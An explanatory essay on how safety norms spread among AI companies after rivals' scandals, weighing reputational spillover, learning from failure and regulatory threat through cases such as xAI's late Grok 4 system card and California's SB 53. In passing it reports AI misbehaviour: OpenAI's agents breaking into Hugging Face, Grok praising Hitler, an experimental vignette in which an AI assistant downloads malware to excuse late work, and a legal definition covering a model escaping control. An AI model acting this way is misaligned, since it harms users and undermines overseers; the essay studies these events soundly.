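# How safety norms spread across AI companies through rivals' public scandals

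## What safety norms are and how to tell why a company adopted one

A safety norm is a practice that companies in an industry come to expect of one another in order to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. A clear example among companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) is publishing a system card, or model card, with a new model. The card describes the model's abilities, its limits and the dangers found in testing. Although no American statute required it, several leading developers promised at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish such reports for their major releases, as Nolan recounted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

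After a failure disgraces one AI company, its competitors sometimes announce new safety precautions within weeks or months. The disgrace may be the reason, but they may instead have feared a new law or copied a practice they would have adopted anyway. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that scandals will keep the industry careful.

A scandal here means a failure or misdeed that becomes public, is blamed on a named company, and damages that company's standing. Even a dangerous flaw doesn't count if engineers find and fix it in private. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode made headlines, and Nolan reported that xAI apologised for what it called "the horrific behavior many experienced".

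An industry code is a set of rules that companies in an industry write for themselves. A recent AI example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signers announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the pact "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. (It is an impure example, since a president convened the companies and put his name to the text.)

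Frontier risk means large-scale harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The standard example is help with biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, uses the term "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological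 or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Scandals and frontier risks don't always occur together. Grok's remarks about Hitler caused a scandal but fell far below the California threshold. The 2025 test results on biological weapons concerned one of the gravest frontier risks, and companies added safeguards because of what they had found in their own tests, not in response to a rival's scandal.

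### Policy, practice and expectation

Carnegie Endowment (2017) defines a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", which it calls a now standard definition. It complains that policy discussions and press coverage often apply the word to policy instruments that are not norms. For AI companies, it helps to distinguish between a written policy (what a company has said it will do), a changed practice (what its staff do) and a shared expectation, which exists when other companies treat a lapse as a fault.

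xAI's record with system cards contains all of these, and they arrived at different times. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. That was policy. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, its most advanced model, with no system card, so the practice was missing, or at least the public half of it was: Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

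The expectation still existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers, Nolan reported. Boaz Barak of OpenAI was equally harsh. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, then insisted that "it's not about competition". Such rebukes are good but imperfect evidence that a norm exists. Few people criticize a rival for skipping something that nobody expects, but competitors gain from a rival's embarrassment. Google and OpenAI had also been lax about the norm, as both had released models earlier that year before the matching cards were ready.

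xAI then changed course. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about five weeks after Nolan's story, and the company published it along with a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong two weeks later, a critic judged that the framework achieved very little reduction in risk. If the critic was right, much of the change was symbolic adoption, which means announcing a practice without changing conduct to match. The publishing itself did last. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April of the next year, covers malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

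By that April, however, California had enacted Senate Bill 53. The law, passed in September 2025, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, and a system card with the required information counts. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Because an expectation among companies had become a legal duty, we can't tell from the April 2026 card alone which of the two xAI was meeting.

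Even a sincere change of practice may lower risk by less than expected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the race between AI developers mathematically. In that model, if audits made safety research more productive, companies would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would undo 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

### Three possible causes, often at the same moment

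A company may change its practice after a rival's scandal because it fears the same blame or damage to the whole industry's reputation. It may also respond to regulatory threat, a credible prospect that government will impose rules if companies do not act. The third possible cause is example, which requires no scandal. The company copies a practice because a respected competitor has it or because new staff bring it with them.

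A change that follows a company's own scandal is an own-scandal effect, as distinct from a rival-scandal effect. xAI's model card is one example. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which graded AI companies on safety, describes another. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what staff may say against the company. By the time of the report, none of the other graded companies had published theirs.

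The order in which companies adopt a practice also matters. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article about norms between states, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that norms emerge, spread in a "cascade", and then become internalised, with different motives at each stage. If companies behave at all like states in this respect, the first adopter and the fifth may have quite different reasons, so each company's reasons have to be examined separately.

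That is hard to do, because a scandal usually coincides with other pressures. By September 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Duball credited that incident with igniting the safety push that followed. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in. OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over it. Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation, which Trump opposed, but the accord mentioned future "laws or regulations", as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An executive who signed that afternoon could have had in mind the break-in, the press, the lawsuit, a possible future law, the president's wishes, or the five other companies that were signing.

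Scandals also give rivals technical information. After the MechaHitler episode, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about the earlier remarks. The company changed the model's instructions and published the details. A competitor whose chatbot also searched the web could have used that explanation to fix its own product without being worried about its reputation, but outsiders could not have distinguished that fix from one made out of fear of a similar scandal.

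A single event can also affect every company at once. Earlier that September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning about AI's threat to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. Statements clustered like this may be separate reactions to the same news, even though they look like a norm spreading from company to company.

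### Four tests of cause

The following tests help to sort out such cases.

1. **Timing.** Did the company adopt the practice after the rival's scandal, and not before it?
2. **Exposure.** Did companies more open to the same blame move sooner?
3. **Record.** Does the company's own record name the scandal as its reason?
4. **No threat.** Did similar companies that faced no regulatory threat also move?

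The timing test is better at ruling out a scandal as the cause of a norm than at confirming it, and it depends on finding the true starting date. In mid-September 2026 the press learned that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body for their industry. The talks had begun before Amodei's public call for companies to coordinate, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, traced them to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. So September's alarm did not start the talks, though a reader could easily have thought so from the date of the news. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face break-in played a part, since that also happened in July.

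The exposure test uses the adoption lag, which is the time between the triggering event and a given company's adoption of the norm. A company that sells a similar product to similar customers as the disgraced one has more to fear, so its lag should be shorter if fear of blame is driving adoption. However, lawmakers tend to look at the same companies first, so a short lag fits regulatory threat nearly as well. The test is better at separating the effect of scandal from the effect of example, because a company that merely copies others has no special reason to hurry when its own product shares the flaw.

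Some records are better evidence than others of why a company adopted a norm. A press release is easy to issue, and few companies want to admit that a competitor's scandal frightened them, so a release that doesn't mention the scandal is almost no evidence that it had no influence. An internal email from the week in question is much better evidence. Senate Bill 53 has added a source that falls between the two by requiring a large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

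The no-threat test is the hardest to run, because few AI companies are free of regulatory threat. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed a law on frontier AI by mid-2025, but companies can also face pending bills. California's bill dated from January of that year and was pending when xAI published its first model card. Chinese developers make a poor comparison group, since China already regulated advanced AI and, in the institute's view, public self-governance is far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The California law allows a rough comparison, because its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But smaller companies also get less press attention, which could also explain a difference between the two groups.

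### The tests on an invented case

Suppose five companies sell AI assistants that handle customers' email. On 3 March a newspaper reports that the assistant made by one of them, Alder, has sent patients' medical letters to strangers. The practice in question is a confirmation step, in which the assistant must ask the user before it sends an attachment. On 15 April a senator introduces a bill that would require this step in the country where every company except Elm does business.

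| Company | Its product | Adds the step | What its own record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | The assistant at fault | 10 March | An apology for the leak |
| Birch | Much the same as Alder's | 20 March | A plan from 10 January that schedules the step for March |
| Cedar | Much the same as Alder's | 24 March | A memo from 5 March: the same thing could happen to us |
| Elm | Much the same, sold abroad where no bill is in prospect | 12 May | Nothing about reasons |
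| Dogwood | Seldom sends attachments | 2 June | A notice to customers that cites the bill |

Alder's change was a response to its own scandal, so it is excluded. Birch's change had the shortest lag of any rival's, at 17 days, but it fails the timing test because Birch had decided on it in January and kept to its schedule.

Cedar is the strongest case for a rival-scandal effect. It acted 21 days after the story broke, its product had the same weakness, and it gave its reason in a private memo two days after the news. However, Cedar's lawyers may have expected a bill before any senator had drafted one. Elm's case eases that doubt a little, because Elm sold a similar product and added the step after 70 days with no bill to fear. But three competitors had the step by then, so Elm may only have copied them, and its record doesn't show whether it did.

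Dogwood was the least exposed and the slowest, at 91 days, and it cited the bill. That suggests it was responding to the threat of regulation. But if the senator wrote the bill because of Alder, the scandal did change Dogwood's practice, through the legislature. The same scandal might not have changed it in a year when no senator took an interest.

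## The case that rivals' scandals spread safety practices

In the invented case, Cedar's managers read about a competitor's scandal and wrote to each other that the same thing could happen to them. According to the view set out here, this reaction is common and is the main way safety norms spread between companies. The argument has five steps.

1. A failure becomes public.
2. Outsiders blame the whole category of products or companies, and not only the company at fault.
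3. Competitors raise their estimate of the chance that the same thing will happen to them.
4. A remedy becomes visible, often because the disgraced company adopts one.
5. As more companies adopt the remedy, holding out becomes embarrassing.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, and usually in industries far from AI, such as coal mining, banking and car manufacturing.

### How a scandal changes the calculation

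Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant could add a safeguard for $15 million a year. (All figures in this example are invented.) The safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a scandal that would cost the company $500 million. The managers put the current chance at 2 percent, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. They refuse the safeguard because it would save them only $5 million a year, which is less than it costs.

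Then a competitor suffers a scandal of this kind, and the managers raise their estimate to 10 percent. The expected loss is now $50 million a year and the safeguard saves $25 million, so they adopt it. Only their estimate of the risk has changed, not the safeguard or the product.

Adopting a safeguard pays when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the estimated yearly chance that the company has a scandal of its own, *r* is the share of that risk the safeguard removes, *L* is the loss from the scandal and *c* is the safeguard's yearly cost. In this example the break-even chance is 6 percent, so a rival's scandal that raised the managers' estimate from 2 percent to 5 percent would worry them but not lead them to adopt the safeguard.

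Raising the estimated yearly chance of a scandal from 2 percent to 10 percent can be reasonable. Suppose the managers had thought there was a one-in-five chance that all assistants of this type share a flaw that creates a 10 percent yearly chance of scandal, and that without the flaw there was no such risk. One fifth of 10 percent gives the original 2 percent. If the competitor's scandal proves that the flaw exists, the right estimate becomes 10 percent. But if the competitor failed for a reason specific to that company, such as a dishonest contractor, the managers have learned nothing about their own product and should stay at 2 percent. The argument therefore works best for companies that build similar products in similar ways.

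A rival's scandal can also change the expected loss and the cost of the safeguard. The second company to fail may lose more than the first, since critics can say it had fair warning. If the loss is $800 million, the break-even chance falls to 3.75 percent. And if the disgraced company publishes its repair, competitors may be able to copy it cheaply. At $4 million a year, the safeguard would be worth its cost even to managers who never changed their estimate of the chance of a scandal.

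### A failure becomes public

Managers normally hear too little about other companies' failures. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the organisations managers can observe are the survivors, and that books and the business press prefer success stories. Managers also tend to miss weak signals, whereas a scandal is hard to overlook. In research described by Stanford University, Haunschild and Miner studied 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 and found that companies chose their investment banks by looking at how other clients had fared, but only when those earlier results were extremely clear.

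The communication scholars Ananny and Gillespie, in *Public Platforms* (2016), call the most consequential of these events "public shocks". These are incidents that provoke widely visible criticism of an online platform, call into question how it fundamentally works or what it does to people, and challenge its owners to behave differently. A shock often starts a cycle in which the public becomes indignant and the company responds by making an exception to its usual practice.

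The main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, demand for rides rose and Uber's pricing algorithm raised fares, reportedly more than doubling them in many cases. Customers called it price gouging. Uber suspended the increases on 1 November and paid drivers double for about a day, at a reported cost of $100,000. New York's attorney general investigated, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its prices in emergencies. It applied the cap across the United States, but not abroad. That December, as people fled a hostage siege in Sydney, the algorithm raised fares to as much as four times normal. After more criticism, Uber offered refunds and later apologised.

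Here Uber was responding to its own scandal, and the remedy did not even reach all of Uber, let alone its competitors. Ananny and Gillespie doubt that public shocks work well as a form of governance. They argue that outcries tend to focus on one platform even when others plainly share the fault, and that they fade once the company responds or the press moves on. Outcries may even release frustration that would otherwise have built support for something more lasting. So publicity alone is not enough to spread a practice from one company to another. Outsiders, or the competitors themselves, also have to see the failure as relevant to the other companies.

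### Outsiders blame the whole category

In 2009, companies recalled more than 3,900 products after a salmonella outbreak at the Peanut Corporation of America in which 714 people were reported ill and nine died. Sales of jarred peanut butter also fell, although it was neither contaminated nor recalled, according to Arway's 2019 master's thesis, *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*.

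Three management scholars, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, set out a theory of such cases in 2002. They compared an industry's reputation to a commons, a resource such as a village pasture that everyone may use and nobody owns. A herder who adds one more cow gets all of the milk, while the whole village bears the cost of the worn grass. Something similar happens with reputation when outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones but can still punish them, through boycotts, lawsuits or demands for new laws. A careless company keeps everything it saves on safety and its competitors pay part of the price. *Banks' Reputation Commons* states the consequence for companies that outsiders judge by their industry: when one badly violates expectations, all of them face sanctions. (Barnett and King later looked for this damage in the share prices of chemical companies.)

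*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst member determines the reputation of all the others.

If this is right, a company cannot protect itself just by being careful. In the invented example, if a competitor's scandal also cost the company $100 million, its own safeguard would not reduce that loss. So it has a reason to want its competitors to adopt safeguards too. It can criticise them in public, as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI did when xAI released a model without a system card, or it can join them in writing an industry code. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the best-known such code, which American chemical companies began in 1989, hoping to repair their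 industry's poor public image.

Two preregistered experiments provide direct evidence that people lump AI systems together. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), American adults read about an assistant at an office with a deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its coworkers got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing happened. Some participants read that the assistant was an AI and others that it was a human.

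Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to do various immoral things. In the first experiment, 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. In the second, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated all AIs and all humans.

| Group that participants rated | Rating after the ordinary act | Rating after the misdeed |
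|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues found that one chatbot's misdeed raised suspicion of all chatbots by more than a point, and that one human assistant's misdeed raised suspicion of human assistants by a similar amount. The chatbot's misdeed also raised suspicion of "all AIs" by more than a point, but the person's misdeed did not significantly change suspicion of "all humans". Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) also found, across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, that people generalised more broadly from the failures of AI systems used in government than from human failures.

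These are good experiments, but they address a slightly different question, because Manoli and colleagues did not ask about companies. Someone who now trusts chatbots less may still think that one developer is much more careful than another, and may even value that difference more than before. The story was also about deliberate sabotage by a machine, whereas company scandals often involve carelessness. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, so we don't know how long the suspicion lasts.

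### When a competitor gains instead

The main objection to this argument is that a company may profit from a rival's disgrace, and may then prefer to advertise how different it is without changing its own practices.

Uber also provides an example of this. In 2017, taxi drivers went on strike during protests at New York's Kennedy airport against President Trump's immigration restrictions, and Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing there. Critics had demanded this after Hurricane Sandy, but this time many customers thought Uber was undermining the strike. They deleted the app and joined its competitor Lyft, which promised $1 million to a civil liberties group, as Arway recounts. Lyft gained customers through a donation and a statement of its values, without having to change how it ran its cars.

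Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen (2006) note that customers may switch to competing products during a recall, and that competitors often advertise more after a crisis. In the invented example, a company might well choose a $3 million advertising campaign over a $15 million safeguard if it expected the campaign to win customers.

In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments on when one brand's scandal harms a competitor. They argue that the scandal must bring the competitor to mind, and that people must take it as evidence about the competitor. Both are more likely when the disgraced brand is typical of its category and the competitor closely resembles it. In a test about a scandal at the shoe company Nike, participants prompted to think about how Nike and Reebok differ thought Reebok less likely to be involved in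 a similar scandal.

That result favours the company that advertises its difference, but Roehm and Tybout also found that a competitor's denial can backfire if nobody had suspected the competitor, because the denial gives people the idea.

Evidence from real markets leans towards shared damage:

- **Car recalls.** The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) describes research by Borah and Tellis on online complaints about cars. A 1 percent rise in concerns about a rival model went with a loss of about $3.8 million a month in sales. The harm was likeliest when the rival was dominant in the market or came from the same country.
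- **Brand attitudes.** *The spillover effects of positive and negative buzz on brand attitudes*, which covers hundreds of American brands, found that negative talk about one brand hurt its competitors and found no evidence that competitors benefited.
- **Share prices.** Kleine, Friederich and Paul (2024), in *Celebrity Endorser Scandals and Competitor Firm Value*, took 121 scandals about celebrities who advertised for a company and compared competitors' share prices with what the market would otherwise have predicted. On average the competitors lost value, and they lost more when the companies in the industry were much alike.

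Kleine and colleagues chose scandals that were not the sponsoring company's fault and could happen to any company that advertises with celebrities, so they expected investors to mark down shares across the industry. But if investors think a failure is specific to one company, such as poor quality control at its factory, they may expect customers to move to its competitors, whose shares can then rise.

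The same distinction should hold for AI. If an assistant leaked customers' email because of a weakness that all such assistants share, competitors would find it hard to claim theirs were different, and a worried customer could easily check. Grok's praise of Hitler was easier to treat as xAI's own problem, since a competitor could point to the instructions xAI had given its model. The view that scandals spread safety norms is therefore much stronger for failures of a shared technology than for failures of one company's judgement.

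Competition can also encourage companies to adopt safeguards. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) describes a tension between working together to protect a shared reputation and competing over reputation. A safeguard can serve both purposes. A company that wants to look more careful than a disgraced rival needs evidence, and a visible safeguard is more convincing than a slogan. But the company may choose the safeguard that looks best rather than the one that reduces the most risk.

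### Competitors learn from the failure

Even if customers blame only the company involved in a scandal, its competitors' managers may conclude that they are running the same risk. The best-known evidence that organisations learn from others' disasters comes from coal mines. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) tested whether a past disaster made future ones less likely, using federal accident records from 1983 to 2006 that covered 20,864 American mines and 938 fatal incidents.

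A fatal mining accident made another less likely, but mostly at the same mine. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*, an article from Madsen's university, reports that a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 percent over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. The chance of a fatal accident at any mine in the country fell by only 2.5 to 3 percent.

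So for a single mine, a disaster elsewhere had roughly a thirtieth of the effect of its own, but that small effect reached thousands of mines. Fatal incidents averaged about 39 a year in Madsen's data, so a reduction of 2.5 to 3 percent lasting a year would prevent about one. The 85 percent reduction at the stricken mine would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident over two years, because an average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years. By this rough calculation, a weak influence on each competitor can still matter in an industry with thousands of members, though frontier AI has only a handful.

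Madsen also could not establish from the mining data how the mines had learned. He guessed that a death elsewhere reminds people that the work is dangerous, so they pay more attention to procedures they already have. But a reminder would surely have its strongest effect in the first months, and the effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, which BYU News attributes to heightened regulation.

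Banks offer a second case. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other institutions had got into trouble. Trouble in a bank's own local market helped more than trouble far away, which fits the idea that managers learn most from companies in a similar position. More surprisingly, banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their outright failures. (For thrifts, which are savings institutions, it made no difference which of the two had occurred.)

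One possible reason is that competitors can learn both what went wrong and how it was fixed from a bank that recovers, but only what went wrong from a bank that closes. If the same is true of AI companies, they may learn most from each other's near misses, which could have caused serious harm but caused little or none, though these are also the easiest events for a company to keep private.

Repetition may also weaken the lesson. Mitsuhashi (2012) studied errors by Japanese nuclear plant operators and found that managers paid less attention to another company's error when it was almost identical to one they already knew about. AI companies may likewise have stopped raising their estimates of their own risk by the tenth leak of private chats at a competitor, even though ten leaks are better evidence of a common flaw than one.

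The mines and the banks did not need a scandal to learn. A fatal accident or a bank failure can matter a great deal to people in the industry without causing a national outcry. Both studies therefore support the third step of the argument better than they support the claim that public disgrace starts the process.

### The remedy becomes visible, and refusing it becomes embarrassing

A company worried by a rival's scandal still has to know what to do. The rival often shows it by fixing its own product publicly, as xAI did after the MechaHitler episode. Competitors then learn that a fix exists, and sometimes roughly what it costs.

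Blame can make it harder for companies to learn from a rival's scandal. Some scholars of disasters argue that investigations often turn into a search for a scapegoat and produce little that would prevent the next accident. Madsen recommended that mine investigators focus more on exactly what had happened and less on punishment. The public anger that frightens competitors may also lead the company at fault, on its lawyers' advice, to say as little as possible, leaving competitors aware that they need to act but unsure what to do.

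Once a few companies have adopted a remedy, those without it start to look worse. In two experiments by Tezer and Tofighi (2021), consumers who knew a product category well trusted competing brands less after reading about one brand's socially responsible activity, even though they had learned nothing new about those competitors. Consumers who knew little about the category showed no such effect. For AI, this suggests that pressure on holdouts will come mainly from people who follow the industry closely, such as business customers, journalists and researchers. Most users have never read a system card and will not notice that one is missing.

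Embarrassment can lead companies to adopt a safeguard even when the scandal itself did not persuade them. The managers in the earlier example, who put their risk at 2 percent, expect a $15 million safeguard to save them only $5 million. If refusing it would now also cost them $12 million a year in contracts with cautious customers, they will adopt it even though they are no more afraid of a scandal than before.

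All five steps seem to have occurred in the American airline industry in 2017, though the practice at issue had more to do with decent treatment than safety. United Airlines had a passenger dragged off an overbooked flight to make room for a crew member, and others on board filmed it. Overbooking was common among airlines, so competitors could hardly say the problem was United's alone, and the remedy was obvious. Southwest Airlines announced it would stop overbooking, and others cut back, according to Arway's thesis. But the thesis also reports that legislators had told United and the other airlines to produce new policies or face new regulations. Southwest may have been thinking of its passengers, the legislators, or both.

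## The case that the threat of regulation does the work

Many economists and political scientists would say that the legislators' warning to the airlines in 2017 mattered more than the public anger. In their view, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law, or to shape it if they can't prevent it. A scandal matters mainly because it makes a law more likely, so a rival's scandal would change little if no legislator took an interest in it.

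### Keeping the public out of politics

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this idea as a three-stage game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. First, polluting companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to enter politics, which takes time and money because they have to organise and lobby. If they enter, the companies lobby too, and the government sets a standard.

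In an invented example, a strict law would be worth $60 million to consumers and winning it would cost them $25 million, so they would gain $35 million by fighting for it. But if the companies voluntarily do cleanup worth $36 million to consumers, the law would add only $24 million, which is less than the fight would cost. Consumers then stay out of politics and end up $1 million better off than if they had fought and won, while the companies avoid the stricter standard.

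A scandal could enter this model by making it cheaper to organise a campaign, since angry people need less persuading. If the cost of a campaign fell to $10 million, the companies would have to offer more than $50 million worth of cleaning up to keep consumers from campaigning. This pressure would apply to every company the law might cover, including those whose own customers had never heard of the scandal.

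Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that higher membership led companies to reduce their releases. This is good evidence that companies respond to organised public pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of regulation, because places with more conservationists also have more people who might picket a factory or avoid its products.

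The strategy works only if voluntary action also reduces the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that tested this with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

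### The shadow of hierarchy

Governments can also use the threat deliberately. Heritier and Eckert (2008) note in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that officials in technically complex fields increasingly rely on private companies to shape policy because the companies know more. "Hierarchy" means the state's power to command. Companies write their own rules in its "shadow" when they know the government will legislate if they don't.

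The theory requires a credible threat, and later work adds that the government should keep some control over how the companies write their rules. Even then, the threat can fail. In a London School of Economics paper, Meyer studied the European intermodal transport industry, which moves the same containers by ship, rail and road. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the threat seemed very credible, and public authorities had comparatively high control over the process, but the expected self-regulation didn't follow. When a threat applies to a whole industry, each company can hope that the others will deal with it.

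### When an industry code pays for itself

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and following an industry code would cost it $20 million. If the code cuts the chance of the law from 50 percent to 10 percent, the company's expected cost falls from $50 million to $30 million, which is $20 million for the code plus an expected $10 million for the law.

If the chance of the law starts at only 15 percent and the code would cut it to 3 percent, the company should refuse the code, because it expects to lose $15 million without it and $23 million with it. The code removes four fifths of the chance of a law in both cases, but in the quieter year that chance is too small for the reduction to justify the code's cost.

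A code is worth adopting when (*q* − *q′*) × *R* is greater than *k*, where *q* and *q′* are the chances of a law without and with the code, *R* is what the law would cost the company and *k* is what the code costs. With these figures, the code breaks even when *q* is 25 percent. A scandal that raised *q* from 15 to 50 percent would make the code worth adopting, even if the managers were certain that nothing similar could happen at their company.

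A code can save a company money even if it doesn't make a law less likely. If legislators copied the code, and the resulting law cost the company $50 million instead of $100 million, a company facing a 50 percent chance of legislation would save $25 million on average, which is more than the code costs.

However, each company would like the others to bear the cost. Suppose the law would affect five companies equally, and each one that adopts the code cuts the chance of a law by 8 percentage points.

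| Companies that adopt the code | Chance of a law | Expected cost to each adopter | Expected cost to each holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | $50 million |
| Four | 18% | $38 million | $18 million |
| All five | 10% | $30 million | – |

All five companies do better if everyone adopts the code than if nobody does. But if four adopt it, the fifth expects to lose $30 million by joining and only $18 million by staying out, so it stays out. The other four can make the same calculation, so the code may never take effect.

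The experiments with voters and officials suggest a way around this problem. If the public is satisfied only if every company joins the code, four members might cut the chance of a law only to 35 percent. The fifth company would then expect to lose $35 million by staying out, and would do better to join. Governments therefore have a reason to gather all the leading companies and have them sign on the same day, which is easier with the handful that develop frontier AI than with thousands of small manufacturers.

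### The AI commitments and laws of 2023 to 2025

The main promises and laws on frontier AI from these years overlap a good deal in content.

| Document | Date | Who signed or must comply | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more that September | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and limits |
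| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, from several continents | Publish a safety framework; do not deploy a model whose severe risks exceed a set limit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Most leading American developers and France's Mistral; xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused | Steps on transparency, copyright and safety that help a company comply with the EU's AI Act |
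| California's Senate Bill 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | The same thresholds | Much the same, with registration for large developers |

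In July 2023 the White House had no AI statute to enforce, but it announced that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. The AI companies that signed its voluntary commitments agreed to keep them until regulations on the same matters took effect. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government.

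No scandal at an AI company explains the timing. The closest candidate came that February, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter, but the commitments dealt mostly with other dangers, such as the theft of models and help with biological weapons. ChatGPT's success probably alarmed governments more than any company's scandal did.

Not all the signers were trying to avoid a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year. In the example of the five companies, the four that adopt the code each expect to lose $20 million more than the holdout, so they might welcome a law that made the holdout pay too.

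The timing of the Seoul commitments fits well with the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to adopt safety norms. Companies signed them on 21 May 2024. On the same day, EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval and California's Senate passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The shared date was a coincidence, because the organisers had scheduled the summit long before, but the companies knew both measures were coming.

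A scandal broke that week over the restrictive clauses in OpenAI's agreements with departing staff. It came too late to explain much, since, according to CSIS, the text was probably worked out in negotiations with the companies over the preceding weeks.

The AI Act backed the EU code with legal force. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and it allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue from August 2026. Companies could not prevent a law that was already in force, so they signed the code to make compliance simpler and more predictable. Meta refused to sign but remained bound by the Act.

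The Commission published the code two days after Grok's praise of Hitler, but independent experts had been drafting it since the previous autumn. The code also complicates the explanation of xAI's model card and safety framework that August. They followed the company's own scandal, but they also followed its signature on the code's safety chapter by about three weeks. (The Act itself gave models already on the market, such as Grok 4, until August 2027.)

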